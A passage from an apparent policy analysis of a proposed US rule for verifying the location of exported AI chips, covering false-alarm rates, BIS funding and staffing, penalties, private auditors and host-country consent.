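Avellar and Grunewald assign the technical work to chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. The chipmaker would give a secret key to each chip that lacks one and distribute the firmware and software that chips need to respond to a landmark server. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, so chips without suitable security hardware would need another method, such as inspections.

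Chipmakers would also set up the landmark servers in or near the main data center hubs. BIS could then periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start a check against the nearest server.

This arrangement saves BIS money but puts Nvidia in charge of testing whether its own customers have broken the rules. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running a few servers of its own and comparing the results, or by having an outside body operate the network. The amendment extends the 2018 law's confidentiality rules to the location data.

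### A hundred false alarms a day

Even a very accurate system would produce many false alarms. Take three assumptions, none of which is a measurement:

- BIS requires checks on 1 million exported chips.
- Each chip gets one check a day.
- A chip that has not moved fails 0.01% of its checks, or one in 10,000.

That produces 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. The table shows how the daily number changes with the error rate and the frequency of checks.

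| False alarm rate per check | Daily checks | Weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 143 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,429 |

A mandate could plausibly cover a million chips. American officials approved nearly 900,000 for China alone in six months of 2026, though Nvidia later stopped shipping there. The number of tracked chips would also grow as each year's exports were added to the total. Four million chips would mean 400 false alarms a day.

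The 0.01% rate may be optimistic. IAPS researchers found that lawfully located chips might fail a strict distance test more than half the time on existing networks. But if a chip always fails because the nearest server is too far away, the remedy is a closer server, and BIS could treat that chip differently from one that passes for months and then starts failing.

Most alarms should never reach BIS. If a switch fails in a data center, hundreds of chips may stop responding at once, and an engineer can deal with them all together. The software can also retry an hour later. If 95 of the 100 daily alarms cleared up within the repair period, companies would have to report five a day, or about 1,800 a year.

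Whether BIS should investigate those reports depends on how much smuggling there is. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 of the million chips in a year and every one goes silent for good. BIS would receive 2,800 reports, including the 1,800 false ones, and about one in three would be real, meaning that it involved a smuggled chip. If smugglers diverted 50,000 chips, nearly all the reports would be real. If they diverted only 50, fewer than 3% would be. The system would therefore be most useful when smuggling was common, and when smuggling was rare, BIS would have to guard against the risk that staff might start to ignore the reports.

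### When a chip goes silent

Under the June amendment, a chip's failure to respond to a check would not by itself be an offence, and the amendment keeps the committee text's allowance for repairs. The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips that remain unconfirmed, so Commerce could omit it. Without that duty, a company could run its checks every day without reporting the failures to anyone.

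If the rule included the duty, a company that broke it would face the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act. BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose 80 chips in Malaysia don't report their location and the exporter hides this from BIS. At an assumed $35,000 each, the chips are worth $2.8 million, so the largest civil fine would be $5.6 million if BIS treated them as one transaction. That would hurt a small reseller, but a company with billions in sales would probably worry more about losing its export licences.

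BIS would find it harder to punish the data center. It can fine a Malaysian company but may struggle to collect the money. It could instead refuse the company's next license application or put the company on the Entity List, which would make it hard for the company to buy American chips at all. Nobody would switch off the chips that weren't reporting, since Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch.

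### BIS's money, staff and computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. That included a $44 million increase, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. President Trump signed the bill into law on 23 January 2026, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency promised that its request for that year would "finally" give it the resources it needed, but a year later it asked for $450 million.

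The request has support from both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress in an April letter to fund the whole increase. The House spending bill would do so, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The vote followed party lines, but the Democrats objected to the wider bill rather than to the increase. As of 9 December, there was no sign that the increase had become law, and government funding was due to run out two days later.

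Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Torres Trade Law reports that enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, with 370 more positions, though another of its articles on the same request puts the total at about $255 million. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the new staff would include 290 agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told appropriators that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true, but expecting fines to cover the cost gives BIS a reason to prefer cases against rich American companies to cases against smugglers abroad who may never pay.

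BIS also wants 38 specialized engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. They would be especially useful for a tracking rule, because someone has to judge whether an odd response from a chip comes from a network fault or an attempt to cheat.

Filling the jobs could take years. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2027 request would fund 1,077, an increase of 492 in three years, compared with 182 in the previous eleven. GAO recommended long-term workforce planning, and Commerce agreed.

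Even the larger agency could not investigate every alarm. If all 36,500 false alarms in the example went to the 290 new agents, each would get about 126 a year, or one every two working days, on top of any other cases. The ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would each get about 3,650 a year.

Site visits would be even scarcer. BIS wants to station 40 more export control officers abroad. If each made 100 visits a year and checked only chips, they could complete 4,000 end-use checks, enough for about one in nine of the false alarms. But they also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else that BIS controls. A team that size could handle the 1,800 unresolved reports, but probably not if officers also had to visit other data centers at random.

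The agency's computer systems are another weakness. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described its technology as outdated, a long-standing complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers* noted that yearly licence requests had doubled to 40,000 in a decade while enforcement funding stagnated. Matt Borman, then a senior BIS official, joked about how thinly his staff were stretched between Russia, China and everything else.

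CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* says better software could catch, for example, a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Chip tracking would require linking records in a similar way. A million daily checks would produce 365 million results a year, which an ordinary modern database can store. It is harder to link each serial number to a licence, an owner and a building, and to keep that record correct as companies replace and resell chips. Better software would also give BIS's agents more suspects to investigate.

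### Private auditors and stronger customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald think the most practical methods rely on companies working alongside BIS. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, who would inspect data centers, direct video tours and review companies' paperwork. No such accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would file standard reports on a BIS website, where software could compare them with licences and shipping records and send suspicious reports to officials.

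An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays would have a conflict of interest, because an exporter whose missing chips are reported may hire somebody more lenient next year. BIS would control the accreditation, so an auditor who covered for one client could lose all the others, but that would work as a deterrent only if BIS sometimes repeated the audits. If it repeated 5% of them at random, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have about a 40% chance of having at least one of them checked. BIS could also assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund financed by exporters.

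Dummy servers can fool even honest auditors, as the Super Micro case suggests, so accreditation should require auditors to test the keys of a sample of chips.

Stronger customer checks could stop some diversion before export. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have the exporter identify the buyer's owners, directors and data center addresses, and screen them against government blacklists. Commercial services can automate much of this, but they may miss a well-hidden owner if their records are incomplete. The checks also don't cover what happens to the chips after the sale.

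An exporter might have exposed Company-1, the alleged front in the Super Micro case, by asking to see its power contract. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 diverted chips to that case. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the buyer would have needed 120 megawatts, about as much as a large data center. This check would not have required new technology, although executives who allegedly forged other records might have forged the contract too.

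Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge another weakness in their scheme. Exporters would have to report when a customer had bought enough chips to need closer checks, and an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose not to. Software could catch some of these omissions by adding up the exporter's licences and shipments, but it could miss a customer that bought through several companies.

For rented chips, auditors could use a cloud company's usage logs and bills to estimate a customer's total computation. They would multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed used, and the running time. A customer who ran 1,000 H200s at 40% of full speed for 90 days would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Customers could hide a large total by renting from several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

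### What host governments would have to permit

BIS needs the owner's consent, and often the host government's, to inspect a data center in another country. Malaysia's government blocked even Nvidia's attempt to visit a site there.

Timed replies require less of the host country, but it would still have to let the chips communicate with foreign servers and let companies send serial numbers and customers' details abroad. Some countries restrict such transfers. The June amendment directs Commerce to explain how its rule would work under data localization and privacy laws, and to be flexible where necessary. For instance, a local auditor could examine the records and send BIS only the result.

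The United States has considerable leverage over countries that want its chips. Malaysian buyers have generally needed licences since November 2026, and BIS could refuse them if Malaysia's government did not allow any form of check. If BIS used that threat too often, it would support the industry's warning that tracking drives customers away. The threat would be less effective against China, which is trying to depend less on American chips. If China refused inspections of licensed H200s, BIS would have to stop the sales or accept weaker evidence.

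### Chips already abroad

Both the original bill and the June amendment would require no mechanism for a chip already running in Malaysia until somebody moved or sold it. Before a sale, the owner might need new firmware from Nvidia, or could arrange an inspection if Commerce accepted that method.

The same would be true of chips shipped while Commerce was writing the rule, so buyers who disliked tracking would have a reason to stock up in 2027.

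BIS would still have some power over these older chips. The amendment would let it verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", which seems to include chips exported before the law took effect. BIS could also make a new licence conditional on the buyer registering the chips it already owns. A data center operator that wants newer chips would probably agree. The condition would not apply to chips inside the United States, which the amendment exempts, or reach chips already in China whose owners don't plan to seek a BIS licence.
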